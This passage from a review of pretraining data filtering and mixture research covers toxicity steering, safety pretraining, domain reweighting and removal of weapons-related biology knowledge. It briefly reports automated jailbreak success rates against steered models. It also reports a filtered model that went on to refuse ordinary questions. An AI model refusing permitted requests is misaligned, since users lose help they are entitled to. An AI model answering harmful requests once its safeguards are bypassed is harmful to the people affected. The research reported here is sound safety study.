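The argument rests on how models store concepts. A model often represents a concept as a direction in the space of its internal numbers. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

entanglement of *i* = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, over all *j* ≠ *i*

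Here *v*ᵢ is the direction for concept *i*, scaled to length 1. A value of 0 means the direction is independent of all the others, and 1 means it coincides with another direction or its opposite. If toxicity is entangled with another concept, suppressing one also disturbs the other.

The team first tested the idea on tiny models that had to represent 12 features in four dimensions. When one group of features was rare in the training data, those features were more entangled than the rest. As the team added more examples of them, their entanglement fell towards the average for the other features.

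They then trained a simple classifier on the output of each attention head in the larger models to tell toxic from harmless sentences. Attention heads are small units that pass information between positions in a text. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% toxic text than in the model trained with none, but the first model had more heads that were especially good at detecting toxicity, and steering methods rely on such heads.

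#### Results after steering

Without treatments such as steering or preference training, models trained on more toxic text produced more toxic output, up to a toxic share of 20%. After some treatments, the order reversed, and models trained on more toxic text produced less toxic output. Steering shifts the output of selected attention heads away from the toxic direction while the model writes. Preference training, here a method called DPO, teaches a model to favour the better of two answers.

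The table compares models trained on no toxic text with models trained on 10% toxic text. It gives toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 for two sets of prompts, and the last column gives the penalty per token on ordinary web text.

| Toxic text in training | Treatment | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Penalty per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
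| 0% | Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Instruction to be respectful | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| 0% | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 0% | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 0% | Preference training | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% | Preference training | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

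The same steering strength damages some models more than others, so the fairest comparison is between treatments with a similar penalty. With weak steering, the model trained with toxic text did better on both sets of prompts at almost the same penalty. At a penalty of about 2.85, it did much better on ToxiGen but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts. After ordinary instruction fine-tuning, it had only a small advantage. The benefit from steering shrank when toxic text made up more than 10% of the training data.

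The team also ran an automated attack that searches for prompts that make a model answer harmful requests. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 38.5% of 200 requests for the model trained with toxic data and 46% for the model trained without it, a gap that could easily arise by chance. Without steering, it succeeded at least 80% of the time on both models.

These results do not show that developers should turn off their toxicity filters. A corpus with 10% 4chan posts has far more toxic text than most unfiltered corpora. Welbl and colleagues cite estimates that 4.3% of documents in GPT-2's training data and 0.6% in C4 are toxic. 4chan also differs from the rest of the web in slang, format and politics. Li and colleagues measured general ability and toxicity, the theme they had deliberately added, so they could have missed other changes, such as a shift in the model's political views.

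*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) limits how far the argument extends. It tested how well models trained without medical text could learn to tell medical words from non-medical ones. Models generalised poorly when whole medical documents had been removed from their training data, but did as well as unfiltered models or better when individual medical tokens had been removed.

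The paper suggests that toxic text is harder for a filtered model to recognize than medical text, because the model has usually seen the same words in harmless contexts. It has to learn a difference in how the words are used, whereas a model trained without medical text can rely on whether the words are unfamiliar. Filtering therefore need not cause poor recognition, which may depend on the subject and on how fine-grained the filter is.

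### Filtering compared with rewriting

Developers can also keep harmful subjects in a corpus but change how the text presents them. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with filtering in models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and rewrote those that scored 1 to 3 to add context. For example, they turned a page about postcards of lynchings into a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child.

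One group of researchers turned the most harmful pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why. They then rewrote those dialogues as educational articles about ethics.

After pretraining, every model was trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and then trained on school mathematics problems. Training on harmless data like this can still erode a model's earlier safety training. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests afterward.

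| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| All the original web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Pages with a score of 0, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus articles about ethics | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that the model had not learned how to respond to unsafe text because it had never seen any. This would be a failure to recognize unsafe text rather than the amplification of a remaining theme, but they did not test recognition separately or check whether any remaining theme had grown. The five-percentage-point difference is also small enough that chance could explain part of it.

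The filter was also unusually strict. It removed everything that scored above 0, including careful discussion of harm, such as pages that discuss painful history without endorsing it. The result therefore does not show what would happen if a developer removed only the worst pages.

Safety training hid the effect of the pretraining data only temporarily. Before safety training, the standard model complied with 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 11% for a model pretrained with the team's combined safety measures. Immediately afterward, all the models refused nearly every harmful request, so a developer who tested them only then would have missed the difference. The gap reappeared after the mathematics training.

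Adding context gives the corpus a new theme, warnings and moral lessons, which could make a model too cautious. Maini and colleagues tested their models on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects and found no increase in refusals, although they mention a modest increase in the paper's introduction.

The team achieved the lowest rate of harmful answers, about 8%, by also marking unsafe passages with a special tag during pretraining. When they added the tag only during fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that such measures work best when started early. With a decoding method that steers away from text likely to produce the tag, models were safest when the measures began at the start of pretraining. With ordinary decoding, models did better when the measures began at the start or after 20% of the run.

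#### A milder filter in 2026

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) used the same safety classifier but filtered out only documents with scores of 3 or more, about 5.5% of the tokens. Its largest models had three billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. The filtering method left the harmful documents in place but ignored the model's loss on them, so the filtered and unfiltered models learned from the same harmless documents in the same order, with no extra documents to replace the harmful ones.

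The team trained other versions on the harmful documents with short first-person comments added. It also added comments to an equal amount of harmless text. A language model wrote the comments to reflect a written set of values, and they made up about 0.55% of the training tokens.

All the versions with comments resisted attempts to elicit harmful answers better than both the filtered and the unfiltered model. This supports the earlier finding that adding context protects a model better than removing text. Adding the comments only in the last stage of pretraining worked at least as well against these attacks as adding them from the start.

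Minder and colleagues also gave the models moral dilemmas and ranked 16 values by how often each model's choices favoured them. Learning and creativity ranked highest for both the filtered and unfiltered models. Models whose data included the comments throughout pretraining favoured truthfulness and justice instead.

Removing the harmful text therefore had no visible effect on which values came first. This is unsurprising, because removing 5.5% of a corpus can raise an untouched theme's share by at most 5.8%. All the models also had the same post-training on 300,000 conversations written to express the chosen values, which may have hidden smaller differences.

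## Training runs that vary domain proportions and filter strictness

Developers also deliberately raise the shares of some domains in a corpus and lower the shares of others. Researchers who work on data mixtures study how this affects a model, including how well it handles text from domains whose share has not changed.

The oldest methods are fixed rules, which Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, describe as still the usual starting point. Proportional sampling gives each domain a weight equal to its size. Temperature sampling, common in multilingual models, flattens those weights. If domain *i* makes up a fraction *p*ᵢ of the text, its new share is:

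new share = *p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

With *T* = 1 the shares stay the same, and higher values move them towards equality. The multilingual model XLM-R was trained with *T* = 3.33. In a corpus of two languages, that setting would raise a language from 1% of the text to about 20%. Whatever is common in that language's web pages would also make up more of the corpus.

### DoReMi: raising the domains that lag

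Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, replaced such rules with an automatic search that uses two small models:

1. Train a small reference model on the default proportions.
2. Train a second model of the same size, called the proxy. At each step, subtract the reference model's average penalty on each domain from the proxy's. The difference is the domain's excess loss. Raise the weight of domains with a high excess loss, so that the proxy learns more from them.
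3. Average the weights over the whole run and use them as the proportions for the large model.

Subtracting the reference model's penalty keeps the search from favouring text that is simply unpredictable, since both models do badly on it. The proxy's training aims to make the worst excess loss as small as possible:

min over models, max over weights: Σ *α*ᵢ × (proxy's loss on *i* − reference model's loss on *i*)

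Here *α*ᵢ is the weight of domain *i*. The team ran the search on the Pile with models of 280 million parameters, and it changed some proportions drastically:

| Domain | Default share | DoReMi share | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 11.2% | 60.6% | 5.4 |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4% | 5.0% | 12 |
| Philosophy papers | 0.3% | 2.7% | 10 |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% | 0.76 |
| Books3 (books) | 6.8% | 2.2% | 0.33 |
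| Full-text medical papers | 10.7% | 0.5% | 0.04 |
| Scientific preprints | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.03 |

An eight-billion-parameter model trained on the reweighted mix predicted text from all 22 domains better than one trained on the default mix, even though 13 of them had lost share. Its average score on question-answering and similar tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable domains need few examples and very unpredictable ones offer little to learn, so cutting both does almost no harm. They think the extra text from the domains in between then improves prediction across all the domains.

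The weights depend on technical choices unrelated to content. When the team used a one-billion-parameter proxy, the largest increase went to OpenWebText instead of general web pages. On a second dataset, the search started from equal weights and cut news to 2%. An earlier team had also reached 2% by tuning the mix partly on benchmark tasks. A developer who used either mix would train a model on very little journalism, although neither procedure was designed to change the amount of news.

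### RegMix: a regression over many small runs

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, used many tiny models instead of two small ones:

1. Draw 512 random mixtures and train a model with one million parameters on each, for one billion tokens.
2. Fit a regression that predicts a chosen score from the domain shares.
3. Use the regression to predict the score of a very large number of other mixtures, and average the 100 best.
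4. Train the large model on that average.

The method assumes that the ranking of mixtures stays the same as models grow. In a test on 64 models with one billion parameters each, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.97. Together, the tiny runs used about 2% of the compute needed to train one of these larger models.

Depending on the proportions of their training data, the same 64 models scored from 18.9 to 33.5 on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. Their averages over 13 benchmarks ranged only from 43.7 to 47.9. In a separate comparison, the Pile's hand-picked proportions gave an average score of 45.1, its web pages alone gave 46.8, and the RegMix mixture gave 47.3.

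According to the regression, adding philosophy papers improved predictions on every other domain in the Pile, which Liu and colleagues call a non-obvious finding. Because raising one domain's share lowers the share of others, this means only that philosophy papers helped more than the text they replaced. The sampling also kept very small domains, including philosophy papers, from dominating the mixtures, so the result does not show the effect of a large share of philosophy.

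### Predicting each domain's loss from all the shares

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, a paper that first circulated in 2024, looked for a formula in place of a general regression. They trained small models on 32 mixtures of code, books and web pages. A simple exponential function predicted the loss on each domain *i* from the shares *r*ⱼ of all the domains:

*L*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ + *k*ᵢ × exp(Σⱼ *t*ᵢⱼ *r*ⱼ)

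The constant *c*ᵢ is the loss that no mixture can remove, and *k*ᵢ sets the scale of the rest. The coefficient *t*ᵢⱼ describes how training on domain *j* affects loss on domain *i*, and a lower value means that *j* helps more. To choose a mixture for a large model, the team combined this formula with others that predict how loss falls with more training and more parameters.

As an invented example, let the loss on prose be 2 + 1.5 × exp(−1.0 × prose share + 0.3 × code share − 0.5 × web share):

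| Prose | Code | Web pages | Exponent | Loss on prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 70% | −0.52 | 2.89 |
| 20% | 30% | 50% | −0.36 | 3.05 |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | −0.47 | 2.94 |

In the second row, the developer replaces some web pages with code. The model's loss on prose rises, even though it trains on as much prose as before. In the third row, the developer replaces half the prose with web pages. The loss on prose rises less than in the second row, because the model learns a good deal about prose from web pages.

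Moving a fraction *d* of the corpus from domain *a* to domain *b* changes the exponent by *d*(*t*ᵢ_b − *t*ᵢ_a), which is 0.2 × (0.3 + 0.5) = 0.16 in the second row. Only the differences between coefficients affect the predicted losses, because adding the same number to every coefficient and shrinking *k*ᵢ to match leaves the losses unchanged. The formula therefore cannot show whether code itself harms performance on prose or only helps less than the web pages it replaced.

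With that caution, the fitted coefficients for five broad parts of the Pile show that in most pairs, neither part had much effect on the other. Dialogue helped with internet text, while code and mathematics conflicted with prose.

Later comparisons also found trade-offs between domains. *Chameleon* (2025) compares its own mixture with one from Ye and colleagues' mixing-law method, using models with 684 million parameters. The mixing-law model had lower perplexity on scientific preprints (7.55 against 8.31) and code (4.01 against 4.20), but higher perplexity on books (45.06 against 39.23) and web pages. The comparison slightly disadvantages the mixing law, whose weights came from a different dataset. Even so, the choice between the two methods can determine whether a model is better at books or at code.

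### Successors that include model size

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Aioli* that earlier methods for setting domain proportions performed inconsistently. Each assumed some relationship between the proportions and loss but set its parameters inaccurately. The *Aioli* method estimates these parameters repeatedly during training.

Newer formulas include model size. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) predicts loss from the domain shares and the numbers of parameters and training tokens. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) tests its recommended mixtures on models with up to 55 billion parameters, of which 1.2 billion are active at a time, and reports higher benchmark accuracy than earlier methods with less computing power.

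Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, propose an explanation for how adding data from one domain affects what a model learns from others. They assume that domains share common skills, such as grammar, but differ in their rare, specialised ones. A model has room for a limited number of skills and learns those that most reduce its average loss. Adding code makes more of the specialised coding skills worth learning, and these take up room that rare skills from other domains would have used. A formula based on this idea fitted the measured losses better than earlier formulas did, and it used fewer adjustable parameters.

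### Thresholds in what a model learns

Competition for a model's limited capacity can also make memorisation jump suddenly as a domain's share of the training text grows. Gu and colleagues found that their models memorised almost no invented biographies below a certain share, and that this threshold depends on the size of the model. For a model with 70 million parameters and 320,000 biographies, accuracy stayed near zero while the biographies made up 10% to 25% of the training text, and began to rise once their share passed 30%. A model with 410 million parameters and four times as many biographies scored near zero at a 30% share and about 80% at a 40% share.

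Their explanation treats training as packing a knapsack. A fact is worth storing only if it lowers the average penalty more than anything else the model could store in the same space. From this they derive the critical share:

critical share ∝ 1 / (*p* × *M*^(*α*+1))

*M* is the model's capacity and *p* is how often each fact appears within its own dataset. The exponent *α* describes how quickly loss on web text falls as models grow, and was about 0.28 in the tests. Doubling the capacity should therefore cut the threshold by a factor of about 2.4. The direct measurements imply a factor of about 2.2.

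Because of the role of *p*, a model can learn more when some documents are deleted and the rest are repeated. The team deleted some of the biographies and repeated the others more often, so that their total share stayed the same. The 410-million-parameter model had learned almost nothing from the full set. Its accuracy was 37.5% when half of the biographies remained, but almost zero when 62.5% remained. A filter that deletes half of the documents on a subject could likewise cause a model to learn *more* from the other half if the developer repeats them to fill the gap.

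A small change in a theme's share could therefore have a large effect or none, depending on whether it crosses a threshold. However, Gu and colleagues point out that a real source mixes easy and hard material with different thresholds, so the jump may not be visible for the source as a whole. The experiments also tested facts and a simple calculation task. An attitude expressed in different words across thousands of documents may not compete for the model's capacity in the same way.

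### Changing the weights during training

The methods above usually fix one set of proportions before the main run. *ToReMi* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the weight of each topic during training. A clustering algorithm and a language model first give every document one or more topic labels. Every 100 steps, the method compares the average loss on each topic with the average over all topics.

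In the first stage, topics with above-average loss gain weight, up to a limit of 5:

new weight = min(old weight + *α* × (topic loss − average loss), 5)

All other topics return to a weight of 1. After 4,000 steps, the rule reverses. The method then lowers the weight of topics with high loss, to no less than 0.1, on the assumption that high loss is a sign of noise. According to the paper, the second stage raises the weight of the remaining topics, but the printed formula would lower their weight too, probably because of a sign error.

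The team tested this on a model with 124 million parameters. Perplexity fell faster on all the test domains than in ordinary training, but results on language tasks were mixed. A version that used only the first stage scored 5.78% higher on judging grammar, while ordinary training did better on judging how similar two sentences are. When the team scrambled the letters in every document about technology, the two-stage method had the best overall score. The paper describes its data as Wikipedia text in the introduction but as a sample of a broader corpus called Dolma in the experimental section.

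Scrambled letters are an easy case because their high loss does indicate noise. A model also has a high loss on unfamiliar text, such as writing in a minority dialect, and the second stage would downweight that too. Zhu and colleagues did not test for this. One topic could end up with 50 times the weight of another, and document counts would not show the shift.

*DAiSy* (Fan and Jaggi, 2026) selects individual documents during training instead of weighting topics. A small linear model predicts how much each candidate document would reduce the main model's loss on a target set, and the main model trains only on the top-ranked candidates. In one setting, the target was a sample of questions and answers from five reasoning benchmarks. The strictest version keeps one token in 64, so a theme that the selector always favours could become 64 times as common. Benchmark scores improved, and the gains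 remained after instruction tuning. A developer would have to log the selected documents throughout the run to find out which themes had become more common.

### How strict a filter should be

A stricter filter leaves better text but less of it. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) shows this trade-off for models trained on captioned images. A filter that kept about 10% of the data raised average accuracy by 7.5% in a short training run. In runs beyond 450 million iterations, the unfiltered data gave better results, because training on the filtered data had by then repeated each example about 32 times.

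Language models show a similar pattern. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), the best filter for one collection of web text kept only the top 3% at low computing budgets and the top 10% at 10²³ operations. For another collection, the predicted best share at 10²³ operations was 30%. By the share formula, the maximum amplification would fall from a factor of 33 to 10 for the first collection and would be 3.3 for the second at the larger budget. Loosening filters as budgets grow would therefore also reduce how much filtering could amplify unintended themes.

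*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, by a Stanford team, concludes that with enough computing power "the best data filter is no data filter". The main experiment compared a random sample of Common Crawl, about 670 million tokens long, with five filtered versions of it, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the text. The team trained models of several sizes on each version, making many passes over the text for as long as this helped. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually reached a lower loss when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any of the filtered versions. A model with 15 million parameters did better with most of the filtered versions than with the unfiltered sample, however long it trained.

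Larger samples need far more training before unfiltered text outperforms filtered text. For a one-billion-parameter model, the crossover came after about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, three over the two-billion-token sample, and ten over the ten-billion-token sample. Extrapolating to a pool of 240 trillion tokens, the team predicts that at around 10³⁰ operations, no filter would beat a standard set of cleaning rules. That is about 2,000 times the compute of the largest training run in the estimates it cites.

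Several conditions limit the claim. The team left out reweighting and post-training, used no synthetic data, and judged models mainly by their loss on three collections of relatively clean text. The web pages dated from before 2023, so few were machine-written.

In the same study, large models coped well with documents whose words the team had shuffled, and even learned from them. The team instead expects real damage from text that gives a wrong continuation for a familiar context, such as "The capital of France is Copenhagen". In a small check of Common Crawl pages related to exam questions, pages that supported the right answer far outnumbered pages that contradicted it.

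Portrayals of people are closer to the second kind. Friendly and hostile texts about the same group continue the same sentences in different ways, and a larger model's extra capacity does not remove that conflict. The no-filter result is therefore good evidence that large models can tolerate gibberish, but weak evidence that they would be unaffected by a shift in how a corpus describes a group.

One of the team's tests suggests that such a shift might show up in predictions of a document's first token. Adding shuffled documents improved predictions on average, but not for the first token. There, the model has no earlier text to use, so it has to rely on how common each kind of document was in training.

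### What training on a narrow domain does to topic and style

The clearest measurements of this effect come from training a finished model further on one domain. Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, trained GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models on up to a million biomedical abstracts. To separate the effects on topic, style and facts, they had ChatGPT rewrite 1,000 abstracts, changing only one of the three each time. The difference between a model's average loss on the originals and on the rewrites measures how strongly it favours one version over the other.

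The models quickly came to favour biomedical topics and academic style. Styles further from the training text lost more probability relative to academic prose, with rap lyrics losing more than casual writing. These shifts in topic and style explained most of the change in loss on both biomedical text and ordinary web pages, while new factual knowledge explained only a small part.

Topic and style also behaved differently from the biographies that Gu and colleagues studied. Between 1,000 and 10,000 abstracts were enough to produce a strong preference in the first ten tokens of a text. The preference was weaker later in a text, but it kept growing there with more training. Adjusting a few hundredths of a percent of the parameters produced nearly the same shift as adjusting all of them, whereas learning facts required adjusting far more. If pretraining works similarly, a model might pick up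 a change in the general tone of its corpus without the change having to reach any threshold.

Mixing Wikipedia text into the abstracts reduced the bias only modestly, and Zhang and Wu conclude that removing most of the bias would take a high and expensive proportion of general text. *CMR Scaling Law* (2024), a study of how much domain text to use in continued pretraining, reports that loss on general text first rises and then falls, in a pattern that depends on the proportions and the model's size. A recovery in average loss would not show whether the model's preferred topics and style had also recovered.

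The fine-tuning runs used fewer than a billion tokens, almost all from one kind of source. Pretraining mixtures change by smaller amounts over much longer runs, so the size of these shifts does not apply to pretraining. Midtraining is more similar to the fine-tuning runs because it is short and selective.

### What mixture experiments rarely measure

Nearly all of these methods choose proportions by loss or benchmark scores. In their survey, Chen and colleagues define the problem as finding the mixture with the lowest loss on held-out text. They warn that mixtures dominated by narrow or biased sources may complicate later safety training, but they do not test this. Liu and colleagues similarly warn that a model may give biased results for domains that the best mixture leaves underrepresented.

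The benchmarks would reveal little about attitudes. Scores on Social IQA, the one benchmark in the RegMix study about everyday social situations, ranged only from 32.4 to 33.9 across the 64 models. Each question has three possible answers, so random guessing would score about 33. The models were too weak for the test to detect any difference between mixtures.

A few experiments measured more than loss and benchmark scores. Longpre and colleagues measured toxic output after leaving whole sources out of the Pile, and Li and colleagues measured it while varying the share of 4chan posts. Trhlik and colleagues measured gender bias after balancing a small corpus, though they changed sentences rather than domain proportions.

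RegMix could extend such tests with little compute because its regression works with any score. A developer could replace loss on web pages with the difference in loss between a friendly and a hostile version of the same passage, as Zhang and Wu did for topic and style. The 512 tiny runs would then show which domains raise or lower that difference. The developer would still need to confirm the result on larger models, because a model with one million parameters may be too small to learn portrayals that a larger one would learn from the same mixture.

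## Training runs that remove dangerous knowledge

Mixture experiments change the shares of whole domains, but some safety filters target only text that could help someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. A filter that removed such a subject cleanly would leave the surrounding text unchanged. In three recent experiments, researchers trained models with and without text on a narrow subject and checked what else the models lost.

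### A blocklist and a classifier for biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from DCLM, a quality-filtered web corpus, and the other 50 billion came from a midtraining mix with a large proportion of research papers. The team tried to remove "proxy" knowledge, facts about viruses and laboratory methods that are harmless in themselves but related to weapons work. WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice benchmark, tests this knowledge.

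The filter has two stages. The first flags every document that contains at least two of 6,178 blocklisted technical terms, which a language model extracted from research papers. The second uses a small classifier to select which of the flagged documents to remove. A developer who wants a stricter filter can skip the classifier and remove every flagged document.

The blocklist alone removed 8.42% of documents from the main run and 9.36% from midtraining. Adding the classifier lowered the midtraining figure to 4.96%. With a more lenient classifier threshold (0.5 instead of 0.0105), the two stages together removed 0.94% of documents from the main run and 2.02% from midtraining.

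Most of the documents the blocklist removed probably didn't contain the target knowledge. The team used a large language model to check about 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had flagged, and it classified only 11% as containing that knowledge. If that sample is typical, the blocklist correctly removed about 1% of the web documents and removed another 7.5% by mistake.

The classifier also removed harmless documents by mistake. Random samples of what it removed included a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament that Covid cut short, and a question about protecting software code. It often flagged non-technical writing about Covid. A filter aimed at weapons therefore removed some writing about how the pandemic affected trade and sport, although O'Brien and colleagues did not measure how much.

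Removing 8.42% of a corpus can raise an untouched theme's share by at most 9.2%, but the mix of writing about infectious disease could shift much more. The filter keeps pages with fewer than two blocklisted terms, which probably favours popular writing over research. For example, if it removed 90% of the research papers on a disease and 10% of the pages about home remedies, the ratio of remedy pages to research papers would rise ninefold.

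#### Refilling the gap

All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the filtered models went through their data slightly more than once to make up for the removed text. This increased their exposure to every theme that remained.

For the version that used the classifier only in midtraining, the team replaced the removed midtraining documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved. They did this to keep the amount of scientific text similar. This tends to add text that closely resembles what the filter removed. If the replacements came from the same midtraining pool, flagged-but-approved documents would have risen from about 4.4% of the mix to 9.4%.

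#### Scores on wanted and unwanted knowledge

The team tested for the target knowledge in two ways, and random guessing would score about 25% on either test. In the multiple-choice version, the prompt includes the question and all the answers. In the other version, the prompt includes only the question, and the team checks which answer the model gives the highest probability. The team left 405 of the original questions out of the multiple-choice version because three other models could answer them from the choices alone.

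The table gives the percentage of correct answers. PIQA tests common sense about physical objects.

| Filter in main run | Filter in midtraining | Target, choices shown | Target, choices hidden | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 55.8 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 75.7 | 47.3 | 55.9 |
| Blocklist | Both stages | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 76.9 | 54.1 | 55.8 |
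| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 78.4 | 51.8 | 55.4 |
| Both stages | Blocklist | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 77.2 | 48.9 | 55.7 |

Every filter reduced scores on the target knowledge to about chance when the choices were hidden. General knowledge scores on MMLU fell by up to 1.8 points. They hardly changed for the model whose data was filtered with the blocklist in the main run and with both stages in midtraining.

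The largest change in the general scores was that same model's seven-point gain over the unfiltered one on LAMBADA, the last-word test, which has nothing to do with biology. Part of the gain may be noise, because another table in the paper lists the unfiltered model's LAMBADA score as 51.9 instead of 47.1, which would shrink the gap to about two points. The team did not investigate the cause.

O'Brien and colleagues tested neighbouring knowledge with MMLU's high-school and college biology questions. They left out virology and medical genetics, which overlap with the dangerous knowledge being filtered out. They describe the filters' effects on general abilities as minor, but their claim of no apparent net loss covers only subjects outside biology. They present the biology scores in a chart without exact figures.

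EleutherAI writes in *Deep Ignorance*, its blog post about the experiment, that it was surprised removing around 10% of the training data did so little harm. It now suspects that developers more often filter too little than too much.

### Anthropic's classifier experiment

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report a similar test at Anthropic that also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents for comparing classifiers, so they used a language model to write harmful and harmless examples.

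The best classifier on these examples was a large language model with written instructions describing the forbidden content. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that were correct with the share of targets found, was 0.96 out of 1. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94 and used little enough compute to run on the whole corpus.

The large model's advantage disappeared on real text. When Chen and colleagues added the large model to the small one as a second step, filtering slightly raised the harmful-knowledge score. They suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic test examples. A detector's error rates on synthetic documents could mislead an auditor in the same way.

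The team therefore used the small model alone and trained pairs of models, one with the filter and one without. Both training sets had the same number of examples because the team drew the filtered set from a larger pool. New documents replaced the removed ones, so themes that the filter left alone made up a larger share of the training set and appeared in more examples. The team did not publish the fraction of text it removed, so outsiders cannot calculate the largest possible gain.

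For multiple-choice tests with four options, the team reported a relative score:

relative score = (accuracy with filter − 25%) / (accuracy without filter − 25%)

At a classifier threshold of 0.939, accuracy on the harmful-knowledge questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so accuracy above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which is the 33% reduction the team reports. Each accuracy has a margin of 0.4 points, so the reduction could plausibly be from about 25% to 41%. By the same measure, the blocklist that O'Brien and colleagues used throughout training reduced their multiple-choice score by 42%.

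The team tested five useful abilities: prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, and a separate set of chemistry and biology questions. None fell significantly at this threshold. For other thresholds, the team published curves without exact figures. Four of the abilities held up across the curves, while mathematics improved at some thresholds and worsened at others, probably because of noise. Overly aggressive filtering mainly harmed chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to the target.

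### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or delete a whole document, even if only one sentence concerns the topic being removed. Suppose each of 100 local histories is 1,000 tokens long and includes 50 tokens about medical treatment during an epidemic. To remove those 5,000 medical tokens, the filter has to delete all 100,000 tokens, 95% of which are not about medical treatment.

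Ignoring such fragments is not a safe alternative, because models learn from them. GPT-2 picked up some basic French from occasional phrases in English pages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* therefore leaves each page in the corpus and stops the model from learning to predict the flagged tokens:

loss = −Σ *m*ₜ × log *p*(token *t*, given the tokens before it)

The value of *m*ₜ is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other. The model still reads the flagged tokens, so it may learn something about them from their context. A stricter version also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder, which hides it completely but leaves gaps in the text.

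#### Medicine as a stand-in

The models in this experiment had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show dangerous abilities that a filter could reduce, so the researchers removed medicine instead and tried to preserve biology, the most closely related subject. They trained on FineWeb-Edu because even their largest models did poorly on biomedical tests after training on ordinary FineWeb text.

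Token and document filtering were compared on models with 521 million parameters, with between 3% and 50% of the tokens removed from the training data. When both methods worsened predictions of medical text equally, token filtering worsened predictions of biology text less.

The researchers also estimated how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with placeholders did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

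Prediction error falls slowly as computing power grows, so the 7,000-fold figure does not mean the model was 7,000 times worse at medicine. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

#### The cost to nearby subjects

Token filtering slightly lowered the largest models' scores on biology questions but had no visible effect on their scores in other sciences or in subjects outside science. Document filtering preserved this wanted knowledge equally well but left more medical knowledge in the model. In a separate test with models of up to 521 million parameters, stricter token filtering made the models worse at predicting non-medical text as well as medical text.

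One side effect of document filtering appeared only after the researchers trained the models further, to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained on document-filtered text then refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The model trained with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, but did not refuse ordinary questions notably more often. The document-filtered model's exam scores on the wanted subjects had not revealed this problem.

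Token filtering should also disturb the mix of topics and formats less, because a history or novel that mentions an illness keeps nearly all its weight in training. Token filtering could still change how a model portrays illness. If a filter masks the sentences about treatment but not those about suffering, the model learns to write about suffering but not treatment. The experiment did not test for this.

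### Abilities that survive and themes that grow

All three experiments focused on whether wanted abilities survived filtering. None measured which themes made up a larger share of the data afterward, or compared how models trained on filtered and unfiltered data write about epidemics, doctors or laboratories. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may affect a model in unpredictable ways that standard benchmarks do not cover.

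Average scores can also hide damage to a related subject. High-school and college biology are two of MMLU's 57 subjects, so if all subjects counted equally, a ten-point fall in both would lower the overall score by only about a third of a point.

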